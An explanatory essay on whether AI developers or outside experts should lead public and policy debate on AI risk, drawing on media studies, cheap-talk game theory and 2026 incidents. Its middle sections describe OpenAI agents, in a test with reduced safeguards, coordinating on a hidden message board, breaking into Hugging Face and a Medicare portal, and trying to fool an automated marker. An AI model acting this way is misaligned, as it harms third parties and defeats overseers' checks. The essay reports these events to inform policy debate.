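# Who should lead public and policy conversations about AI risk: AI developers or outside experts

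## Who speaks about AI risk, and who has led so far

AI risk refers to the harm that artificial intelligence may do. Some of that harm is already happening, such as biased decisions about loans and jobs, fraud, and hacking by autonomous software. Other harms are forecast, and the gravest forecasts concern catastrophic risk, the chance of very large harm from AI, up to and including human extinction.

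The most capable AI systems come from a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. "Developers" here means these companies and the executives and staff who speak for them. Outside experts, such as academics and researchers at non-profit groups, have relevant knowledge but do not work for a developer. Several developers warn about catastrophic risk while building the systems they warn about, so people have long argued over who should explain the danger to the public and to lawmakers. Developers have inside knowledge of their systems and earn money from them, while outside experts have less access and usually less money at stake. A third camp thinks neither group should lead.

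### The speakers

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the factions published by the American broadcaster NPR in September 2026, described a range of competing voices and ideologies. The picture above the guide showed Timnit Gebru, Dario Amodei, David Sacks, Steve Bannon, Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li. Four of the six (Gebru, Amodei, Hinton and Li) have worked at Google. Sorting speakers by employer is still the obvious way to begin, but it works only roughly because every group has members who also belong to another.

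The best-known speakers on AI risk are the developers' chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Elon Musk also owns an AI company, but he funded AI safety research before he helped found OpenAI, and he has signed appeals against his own industry.

Employees below the executive level increasingly speak for themselves. An employee can also have a role in an outside group. Victoria Krakovna, for example, has worked as a research scientist at Google DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

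Some of the people who speak publicly about AI risk used to work for an AI developer. The most famous is Geoffrey Hinton, who is also an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, so newspapers can introduce him as either a former insider or an academic.

Many academic AI researchers have long had ties to industry. For years, Yann LeCun was both a professor at New York University and the chief AI scientist at Meta. In *Industry, Expert, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen (2019) noted that more and more academic AI researchers were forming ties with companies, and that nobody knew how those ties affected what they told the public.

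Academic AI experts can be less worried about AI than the public. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to each rate 15 of 71 short scenarios of what AI might do. The academics thought the scenarios more likely to come true than the public did, yet saw lower risks and greater benefits in them. The scenarios ranged from medical diagnosis to warfare, so the result concerns AI in general and provides little evidence about views on extinction. Brauner and colleagues also describe the academics as people who shape AI development, so they are hardly outsiders to the field, even though they are outside the companies.

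Non-profit researchers include Gebru, a former insider who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google. Some donors to non-profit work also have ties to the industry. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) names the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, who both hold stakes in Anthropic and fund groups that warn of extinction.

Third-party evaluators, such as the Californian non-profit METR, are outside organisations that test a developer's models or inspect its practices. The UK AI Security Institute does similar testing but is part of the British government, so it also belongs among the officials. Officials may themselves have come from industry. Sacks, described in an NPR caption as the White House's AI and crypto czar, made his career as a technology executive and venture capitalist.

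### Four things that "leading" can mean

People who argue over who should lead often have different jobs in mind. One is raising the alarm, which political scientists would call agenda setting, meaning influence over which problems get attention rather than which solutions are adopted. Another is supplying facts, such as what a system did, in which test, and how often. Interpreting those facts is a separate skill, because the same test result can look like a fluke or an early sign of what is to come. Recommending policy also requires weighing the burdens on people who have nothing to do with AI.

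In a July 2026 incident, different speakers did each of these jobs. OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a goal in a test. Hugging Face raised the alarm by disclosing the break-in. OpenAI and METR supplied much of the factual account in reports the following month.

Commentators then disagreed about what the episode meant. The technology newsletter Big Technology treated it as a glimpse of how a machine smarter than people might come to see them as an obstacle, but called the larger fear speculation for now. Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) took a milder view, arguing that the industry needed to fix its problems, perhaps with a push from law enforcement. It compared AI to the nuclear industry, which has had lapses without ending the world. Senator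 Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman demanding answers about the security failures, and by September Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

An engineer who has read the AI agents' logs is well placed to say what the agents did, but has no particular authority on whether Congress should ban anything. A senator has authority on bans, but no particular authority on what the agents did. Much of the dispute over who should lead comes from treating authority in one job as authority in another.

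### Four positions

The case for letting developers lead is that they understand the technology best. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came close to saying this in a television interview in May 2023. He argued that people outside the industry could not understand what was possible, and that he would rather have the companies set reasonable limits first and the government build rules around them. Critics answer that this lets companies set their own terms. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the power of technology companies, made that complaint in November 2026 about an essay by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. She called the essay the work of a private company advocating policies for its own benefit, according to the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*.

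People who want outside experts to lead the conversation trust them to describe the technology without promoting it. Brennen holds a moderate version of this view. He argued that public discussion would benefit if journalists drew on a wider set of prominent academics for first-hand knowledge of AI's capabilities, failures and risks. The proposal's obvious weak point is company ties, a concern he raised himself.

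A third position is that elected officials and the people AI affects should lead. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued for this in a September 2026 essay, which called for a public democratic process to decide on solutions, involving local officials, educators, health workers and community leaders as well as elected politicians. Science and Culture Today, which quotes a news report of the essay, objects that the plan would give Silicon Valley the powers of government to deal with an emergency that Silicon Valley itself created. The People's AI Assembly presented a less establishment version of the position in October 2026. The news site Coda Story covered the event under the headline "Who will get to define the danger?" and those who appeared included New York's mayor Zohran Mamdani, the former antitrust chief Lina Khan, and writers such as Naomi Klein and Arundhati Roy.

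The remaining position is that the work should be divided by task, with developers disclosing what their systems do, evaluators checking it, and officials deciding how to respond. Journalists already divide speaking roles in a loosely similar way. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) found that journalists tend to match speakers to their fields: politicians appear with questions of regulation and responsibility, business people with economic effects, and scientists with technical uncertainty. But scientists also appeared alongside the most extreme claims about AI, both euphoric and apocalyptic.

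### Who led, and when

Academics and donors brought catastrophic AI risk to wide public attention. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines that outthink people, and that December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The Future of Life Institute, which Krakovna, Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded in 2014, brought researchers together in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and published an open letter asking for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research the same month. DeepMind's founders signed the letter, so developers were involved from the start, although outsiders had organized the effort. In December 2015 Musk, one of the cause's biggest donors, became a developer himself when he founded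 OpenAI with Altman and others.

The next turning point was the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an open letter published on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. They included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, two of the most respected academics in the field, as well as Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generator company Stability AI, was one of the few chief executives of AI firms to sign, while Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not.

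Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May 2023, in an interview with the *New York Times*. He had worked there for about ten years, and his research on neural networks underlies the systems that developers now sell. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. Both sides can cite his case. Even someone of Hinton's standing felt he could not speak freely while working for a developer, which counts against letting developers lead. But people listened to him partly because he had just worked for one.

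Two weeks later Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and this time Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) lists two more signatories from Google DeepMind's leadership, co-founder Shane Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim. Gates also signed.

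The March letter recommended a policy that would have halted the developers' main work. The May statement warned of the risk but proposed no policy and required nothing of developers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed only the May statement. They were willing to lead in raising the alarm, but not to follow outsiders on what to do about it.

Other executives dismissed the warnings themselves. The Future of Life Institute records that LeCun, while at Meta, called the idea of an existential threat "complete B.S." and that the company's president of global affairs spoke of a "moral panic". *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, draws on such dismissals to argue that if talk of extinction served the largest technology companies, their leaders should be spreading it. Among the current leaders of those companies,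 only Musk had explicitly said that AI could wipe out humanity. The others mostly dismissed the danger and praised the benefits. However, the essay's list consists of very large publicly traded companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, where the warnings were coming from.

By September 2026, people who worked at those two companies, or had just left them, were leading the conversation. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew more than 25 million views, according to Science and Culture Today. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Amodei published an essay that month calling on the industry to pace itself. Ough reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, demanded action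 within days of Coxon's post. Musk dismissed the affair as a "psy op".

By then, some outside experts were objecting to the focus on extinction. In the headline of a rebuke to the television presenter Anderson Cooper, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the developers, assured him that AI would not kill everyone by 2030. Marcus held that AI was already doing harm and that constant attention to the end of the world had made matters worse. In November Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also distinguished real safety concerns from extinction claims that she considers unsubstantiated. Not all outside experts have taken this position, and Hinton and Bengio have continued to issue warnings. Still, the positions of 2026 are partly the reverse of what a reader might expect, with some companies sounding the alarm and some outside experts playing it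 down.

### Whom journalists quote

Most people meet these speakers through the news, and researchers have counted who gets to talk there. The usual starting point is a study of British coverage from 2018. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford. They analysed 760 articles, according to Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?*

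The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) reports that nearly 60% of the articles it studied were prompted by industry products, initiatives or announcements, including running shoes and sex robots. Elon Musk alone featured in 12% of the articles. Looking back on the study in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen highlights that 33% of unique sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia and about six times as many as from government. Nielsen adds that researchers in Canada found much the same thing, with AI covered as business news and very few critical voices.

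Industry led the discussion of AI in the press in 2018, but what it expressed was optimism. The press gave companies space to make announcements, and Brennen and Nielsen complained that journalists repeated self-interested claims about AI's value.

Zai and colleagues later made a more detailed count. They analyzed 1,588 articles with substantive content about AI, published from November 2020 to November 2022 in one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Trained coders recorded every interpretation of AI and who offered it. Journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians only 3.2%. With journalists excluded, business people supplied roughly 36% and scientists about 31%. The business share is close to the British figure from 2018, but scientists are much nearer to parity with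 business.

The results depend a good deal on the counting method. When the same team used software to count the people and organisations named in the articles, politicians rose to first place with 32.8%, because the software included actors who were only mentioned as well as those who were speaking.

Counts made since ChatGPT's release are rougher. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, looked at a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. She also noticed that articles called company staff "AI experts" without qualification but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and that they tended to present people from outside the industry as sceptics regardless of what they said.

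The newest large count comes from Carma, a company that sells media monitoring. Its *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* summarises an analysis of 12,000 articles from 2025, across 500 outlets in 37 markets. Chief executives made up 43% of the top commentator groups. Of the coverage that went to AI leaders, Altman had 33%, Musk 27%, Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia 13%, and Amodei, the chief executive most closely identified with warnings, 4%.

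| Count | Material | Unit counted | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | 760 articles, six UK outlets, eight months | Unique sources | 33% |
| Zai and colleagues | 1,588 articles, eight newspapers in four countries, 2020–22 | Interpretations of AI, by speaker | 13.4% (about 36% without journalists) |
| Barakat | Sample from the *New York Times*, January–March 2024 | People quoted | 67% |
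| Carma | 12,000 articles, 37 markets, 2025 | Top commentator groups | 43% (chief executives only) |

The figures in the last column can't be read as a trend, because the four counts differ in what they treat as a source and what they treat as industry, and Barakat's covers a single newspaper over three months. In all four, business people are among the most prominent voices. But each count covers AI news in general, giving a story about a new phone feature the same weight as one about extinction, so we can't tell from them who leads when the subject is risk.

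There is some evidence that the tone of AI news coverage varies with its sources. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded 208 articles published in three leading American dailies between July 2021 and June 2022. The coverage was generally cautious, but its tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who had developed it or were selling it. The study can't establish that the sources caused the tone, since an editor who wants a positive product story may not contact anyone else.

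Reporters also time their coverage to the companies' releases. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, observes that firms constantly release new models and features and that each release generates stories. She sees a lack of follow-up reporting on whether the product worked and whether anyone adopted it.

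## What developers know that outsiders do not

Reporters usually write about an AI model when its developer releases it. By then the developer's staff have trained and tested it and seen some of what it does wrong. They also work with models that are never released. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to an internal-only research model that OpenAI had begun training in May or June. OpenAI first mentioned the model in public on 21 July, ten days after its agents had broken into another company.

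Developers also see test results first. OpenAI could see from its records, for instance, that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking. That record helped explain the attack, because 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Training plans are even harder to observe from outside. In August OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run was on hold, and outsiders have no independent way to learn that a company has planned or postponed a run. Former staff keep some of this knowledge and can share it within limits, but it soon goes out of date.

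### The duty to warn

Some developers say that what they know obliges them to speak. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, an AI executive, apparently Amodei, said "we see ourselves as having the duty to warn". He started from the speed of progress. A few years earlier AI systems had been barely coherent, and now they were approaching the level of a good university student or a PhD, so he thought that the problems they posed for national security and the economy were close. As an argument for developers speaking out, this can be set out in steps:

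1. Anyone who knows of a serious danger to other people, and knows that those people can't discover it in time for themselves, ought to tell them.
2. Developers learn of some serious dangers from AI before anyone else does.
3. The public and lawmakers can't discover those dangers in time unless developers tell them.
4. So developers ought to tell the public and lawmakers about those dangers.

Few people would reject the opening premise. American product-liability law applies something like it to manufacturers, who generally have to warn customers about hidden dangers in their products. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 bear on the factual questions of whether developers learn of dangers first and whether everyone else would otherwise miss them.

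Even if every premise is true, it follows only that developers should raise the alarm and supply facts, not that they have any special claim to interpret those facts or to recommend policy.

The argument is stronger for events a company has observed, such as an agent breaking out of a test, than for forecasts. The executive in the interview relied on scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers give them more computing power and data, and outside researchers can study those too. He conceded that his company's warnings were often extrapolations about a future nobody could be sure of. A developer's forecast may draw on results from an unreleased model, but outsiders can't tell whether it does unless the company shows them those results.

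A warning can also do harm if it frightens people without informing them. Fortune (2026) reported that, in an August 2026 post on X, Amodei rejected the idea that he was responsible for the public's sense of doom about AI, though he acknowledged that there were trust issues.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, was the victim's own account of the attack and the first to be made public. It said that the company had caught an intruder earlier that week and that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. Hugging Face had used a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions to work out when the attack unfolded and which credentials it had touched. It had also gone to the police. But it did not know that the agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running them in a test with reduced safeguards.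 It wrongly guessed that someone had either disabled the safeguards on a commercial model or used a model that anybody can download.

At first, OpenAI didn't know this either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Two days later a security alert flagged odd activity on OpenAI's own systems, and on 20 July its investigators connected that activity to the break-in. That same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) was still reporting Hugging Face's account, and described the attack as apparently one of the first on record driven by an AI agent.

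The programmer Simon Willison built a timeline of the episode from a talk that OpenAI gave about it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out that it was responsible when its staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had a detailed record of an attack by an unknown party, and OpenAI had agents whose recent activity it hadn't examined, so neither company could have given a full account alone.

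OpenAI (2026) publicly took responsibility on 21 July and said that the agents had been trying to steal the answers to their test. It called the more capable of the models involved "pre-release", then clarified a week later that it had never meant to release that model.

On 5 August OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had been communicating on an improvised message board and that the activity leading to the attack had begun in May. On 26 August the company published a 37-page report. The same day METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published a 91-page analysis done at OpenAI's request.

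OpenAI's report was the more embarrassing of the two for OpenAI. According to the company's summary, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand how significant this was. They had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had set up a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. This qualifies the case for developers as speakers, because someone at a company may know about a danger for weeks before the people who speak for the company do.

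Three outside investigators, two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with access to the records, studying what the agents had done and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also improved on OpenAI's original explanation of the motive. Most of the agents had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating, and they mainly wanted to learn how the automated marker worked so that they could fool it into accepting those answers. This motive was missing from OpenAI's first statement and from most press coverage.

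The investigators worked within limits set by OpenAI. The company chose the period they could study, which ended on 13 July, although its agents kept attacking its own systems until 19 July. It could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the work, and it withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators took no payment and stated that OpenAI had cut nothing else important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking it was outside their remit.

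Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents and was less technical than Hugging Face's July report. Wijk and colleagues supplied some of the missing detail by describing the instructions, which had told the agents to solve each task only in the intended way.

Once the evidence was public, an outsider could explain it as forcefully as any company. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI had also used the phrase "warning shot".

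### The Medicare portal

Another of OpenAI's agents had already broken into a government website, and this time nobody outside the company raised the alarm. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and took public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament.

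By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had written up an incident involving one of its models, after reviewing what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. The company reported that the model had found and used a security vulnerability, and that it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information. The Australian government had made the matter public by 24 September (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

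| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July (day 9) | By 12 August (day 54) |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July (day 10) | 10 September (day 83) |
| The public learned whose agents they were | 21 July (day 10) | By 24 September (day 97) |

OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack about a day after making the connection. In the Medicare case, it took at least 29 days to send an email. Services Australia then didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent it.

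The difference may be due to severity, since the Hugging Face attack was much larger. It may also be that Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and called the police, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. Two cases are too few to show which reason mattered more. But the Medicare case shows how much can depend on a developer's willingness to speak up, because Services Australia began investigating only after the email arrived, twelve weeks after the agent got in.

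It also shows that outsiders can prompt a company to examine its past incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Australian breaches during a review of past training incidents, which it began after the Hugging Face attack had come to light. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

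In another case, OpenAI publicly discussed what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company then said that it had to expand its disclosure practices.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a voluntary reporting scheme on 16 September, along with six reports of unintended model behaviour. Any employee can now flag an incident, and company staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives target times of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those needing a little more work, with no fixed limit for complex ones. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that OpenAI told reporters the Hugging Face attack would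 have counted as complex. The incidents that outsiders most need to hear about therefore have no deadline. The six reports did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia about it six days before the announcement.

### Figures that only the company can check

Companies also publish statistics about themselves. Anthropic, for example, publishes an estimate of how much of its AI research its models lead. This estimate matters to people far outside the company because AI that does most of the work of building better AI might improve faster than governments can respond.

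To check the estimate, an outsider would need a list of the research tasks that Anthropic carried out, a rule for deciding whether a model led a task or only helped, and enough records to apply the rule again. The tasks and the records are inside the company. Publishing the rule would help readers understand the number, but they still couldn't reproduce it. Changes in the number would also be hard to interpret. If Anthropic started giving its models lots of small jobs that no researcher would have bothered with, the models' share of the work would rise even if they had become no more capable. Comparing the number with a rival's wouldn't solve the problem, because the rival might use a different rule to distinguish leading from helping.

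OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack includes figures of the same kind. The company says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says that the safeguards in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the ExploitGym test. Both claims may well be true, but readers have only the company's word for them, because Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI ruled out assessing safeguards. OpenAI also warned that the six reports from September describe individual cases and don't indicate how often its models misbehave, which a lawmaker would probably want to know.

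Access to the raw records helps a great deal, but how much depends on which records outsiders get and how they can examine them. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later added a broader, overlapping set of nearly 1,200. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit. They could not question the main model behind the attack. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged that it could have misled them.

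According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go further, for example by examining whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Others have proposed placing evaluators inside the companies or legally requiring developers to report incidents. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

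OpenAI agrees in principle that its word isn't enough. In the post announcing the September scheme, it said that decisions about AI should draw on "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

### What outsiders know better

A developer knows what its model did in a test, but other people often know more about what happens once AI is in use. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack on their company with the leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked them, because the filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one. The staff had to use GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own machines. Hugging Face learned from being attacked that filters meant to prevent cyberattacks can also obstruct a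 defence, something OpenAI's logs could not have shown.

A developer can count how many teachers use its chatbot and may be able to see what they ask it, but it can't tell from those conversations whether their pupils learned more that year. A school can find that out from exam results. Similarly, an employer knows whether it hired fewer junior staff after buying an AI product, and a labour economist with data from thousands of employers can check whether the pattern holds more widely. The economist can also compare firms that bought the product with firms that didn't, while a developer mostly has data on its own customers.

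Political effects are also easier to judge from outside. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the breaches were "not super sophisticated", and he may have been right about the engineering. But Australians prize Medicare, and the story dominated the headlines because a foreign company's software had entered government systems without permission. OpenAI had emailed its report of the breach to an inbox for public tip-offs, and an Australian official could have told the company that it needed to go to someone more senior. The government responded with a taskforce and a review by its agencies, and the affair strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

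Outsiders are also better placed to compare different companies' models, because each developer knows its own unreleased models but has to guess at its rivals'. OpenAI predicted in August that many other companies' models would soon be as capable of such attacks as its own, but its inside knowledge gives it no special authority on that question. To compare models' hacking skills in its statement of 21 July, it used a chart from the UK AI Security Institute, which had put several companies' models through the same exercises. However, outside evaluators can compare only the models they are able to test.

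## What a warning is worth when the speaker has a stake

Outsiders can't check much of what developers say about danger, so they have to judge it partly by who is speaking. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on how investors, customers and lawmakers feel about AI. That stake alone isn't enough to show whether their warnings are true, as some simple arithmetic shows. Some people dismiss the warnings as worthless because of it, and others think they must be true because no company would talk down its own product for nothing.

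### How far a warning should move a listener

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger from AI is serious, and a speaker with inside knowledge then warns about it. How much the listener should change that estimate depends on how likely the speaker was to give the warning if the danger is serious, and how likely if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second.

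A speaker who gains from alarm, perhaps because it impresses investors, might warn about 80% of serious dangers and 60% of those that aren't serious. If 20 out of 100 possible dangers were serious, the speaker would warn about 16 of them and 48 of the other 80. Only 16 of the 64 warnings would concern a serious danger, so hearing one should raise a listener's estimate that the danger is serious from 20% to just 25%.

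Another speaker might lose by warning, perhaps because it frightens customers away. This speaker might warn of 50% of serious dangers and 5% of the others, a ratio of 10. Out of the same 100 dangers, the speaker would warn of 10 serious ones and 4 others, so a listener who hears a warning should put the chance that the danger is serious at 71%.

| Speaker | Warns if serious | Warns if not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief after a warning | Listener's belief after silence |
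|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from alarm | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 25% | 11% |
| Loses by warning | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% | 12% |

The reluctant speaker keeps quiet about half of the serious dangers, which is not admirable, but a warning from that speaker is much stronger evidence than one from a speaker who warns readily. A warning's value as evidence depends on how much the truth affects whether the speaker gives it.

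These numbers are hypothetical. Nobody has measured how often AI executives warn about dangers that turn out not to be real, and people who disagree about developers mostly disagree about which of these two speakers a developer resembles.

A listener who doesn't know whether the speaker gains from alarm might give each possibility an even chance. The right answer is then 33%, which is below the midpoint of 25% and 71% because speakers who gain from alarm give many more warnings. Hearing a warning therefore makes it more likely that the speaker is one of them.

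Hearing a warning from more speakers doesn't necessarily help either. If three speakers who gain from alarm form their views independently and all three warn, the listener should raise their estimate to 37%. But if two of them would have echoed the first whatever the truth was, the estimate should stay at 25%.

### Advice from a biased expert

The speakers in that example could only warn or keep quiet. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes an expert who can say anything to a decision-maker, but would prefer a somewhat different decision from the one the decision-maker would choose with the same knowledge. The expert can make any claim without expense or penalty, and nobody can check it. Economists call this cheap talk.

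Suppose a company knows exactly how dangerous AI is and wants officials to respond a little more strongly than the danger merits. If officials believed whatever figure the company gave for the danger, the company would overstate it. Officials would expect this and adjust the figure down, which would give the company a reason to overstate it even more, until officials could learn nothing from an exact figure.

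Rough statements about danger can still be informative. If officials will only take "low" or "high" seriously, a company that knows the danger is low may not want to say "high", because officials would then respond far more strongly than even the company wants. The more the company and officials differ in the response they want, the rougher the statements have to be, until nothing the company says is informative.

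In the standard numerical version, danger runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Officials want a response equal to the danger, and the company wants one equal to the danger plus a bias, *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the solution. With *N* different messages, the lowest message covers a length of (1 − 2*b*N(N − 1)) / N on the scale, and each later message covers 4*b* more than the one before.

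With a bias of 0.1 and two messages, the lowest range has a length of 0.3. With three messages its length would be negative, so there can be at most two, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Officials respond to each message with the midpoint of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company that knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. If the danger is any lower, it prefers to send "below 0.3".

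When the bias is 0.25 or more, no message is informative. Even a company that knew the danger was zero would want a response of at least 0.25, so it would like 0.5, the response officials choose when they know nothing, at least as much as zero.

If a company leans towards warning by 0.1, its reassurance is more precise than its warning. "Below 0.3" places the danger within less than a third of the scale, while "above 0.3" could mean anything from moderate to extreme danger. If a company leans towards reassurance by the same amount, the dividing line moves to 0.7 and the warning becomes the more precise message. This matches the earlier example, in which the warning worth hearing came from the reluctant speaker.

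Two rough messages also reduce the officials' expected loss by about 63% compared with none. The company benefits too, because without them officials wouldn't believe it even when it had something urgent to report. Its bias therefore hurts the company too, which gives it a reason to offer evidence that others can verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from a family of models, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which speakers can hold information back but can't lie. A forecast about next year's AI models is cheap talk, while the records that OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine after the Hugging Face attack are closer to the second family, although OpenAI controlled what the investigators saw.

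The theory assumes that the listener knows how biased the speaker is and in which direction, but people disagree about both when the speaker is a developer. The strictest cynics would say that developers want the public alarmed whatever the facts are. In that case, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains, their talk can't convey any information. But a developer that would suffer in a disaster shares some interests with the public, and that can be enough for a rough message to get through. People also tend to be more forthcoming than the theory predicts, at least in the laboratory experiments that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review.

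### Amodei's call to slow down

The best recent test case for these ideas is Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Amodei wrote that companies had to slow the rate at which they were making AI more capable, so that safety work could keep up. One reason he gave was that, since roughly that summer, AI had been speeding up its own development (recursive self-improvement). He also cited the Hugging Face attack, and worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, possibly doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

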